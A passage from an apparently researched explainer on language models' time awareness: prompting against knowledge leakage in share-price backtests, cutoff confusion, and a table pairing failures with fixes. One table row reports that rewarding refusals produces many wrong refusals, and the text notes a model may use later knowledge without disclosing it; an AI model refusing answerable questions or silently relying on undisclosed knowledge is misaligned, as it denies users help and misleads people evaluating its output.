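No prompt worked on every task. The instruction nearly stopped GPT-4o from repeating real share prices, but the model did not replace them with sensible estimates. The average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491 dollars. In a fourth task, which asked for facts about a topic, later knowledge appeared in roughly 10 to 23 per cent of cases whatever the prompt.

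Some of the figures are hard to interpret. A share-price forecast counted as a leak if it missed the real price by less than 3 per cent of the starting price, but a forecaster that didn't know the real price would sometimes come that close by luck. The questions about events were worded in the past tense ("was"), which reveals that the event has already happened. In the paper's example, the model is given the date 28 January 2012 and asked when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, which happened two weeks before that date. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

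A prompt can't remove a model's knowledge of later events, and the model may use that knowledge without mentioning it. For a strict backtest, a model trained only on text from before the test period is a better choice, even if it is less capable.

### Which method suits which failure?

| Failure | Method | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know today's date | Put the date in the system prompt | The stated year changes, but verb tenses may not |
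| It rejects the date it is given | Replace fine-tuning examples that doubt recent dates with ones that accept them | Tested on one model with a small set of examples |
| It misjudges its own cutoff | State the cutoff in the prompt | Its knowledge of a subject may end earlier |
| It knows a newer answer but gives an older one | Name the year in the question, or fine-tune on recent answers | The year used in fine-tuning goes out of date |
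| The answer changed after the cutoff | Search, perhaps when an internal signal suggests a change | The search may return old pages |
| It follows an outdated document | State when each rule applies, or rank documents by date | Depends on correct dates |
| It answers when its text has no answer | Reinforcement learning that rewards refusals | Many wrong refusals, and little transfer to other subjects |
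| It uses later knowledge in a backtest | Train only on text from before the chosen date | A new model for every date |
| It believes a false date on a page | Possibly pre-training with some wrong dates | Apparently untested |

The table omits parameter editing because the edits van Adrichem and colleagues tried changed either the stated year or the verb tenses, but never both.

Some of these methods could work against each other. Training a model to accept the date in its system prompt may also make it more willing to believe the date on a web page, which is much less reliable. Fine-tuning could teach the difference by pairing a true date in the system prompt with a false one on a web page, and rewarding the model for relying on the first and questioning the second.
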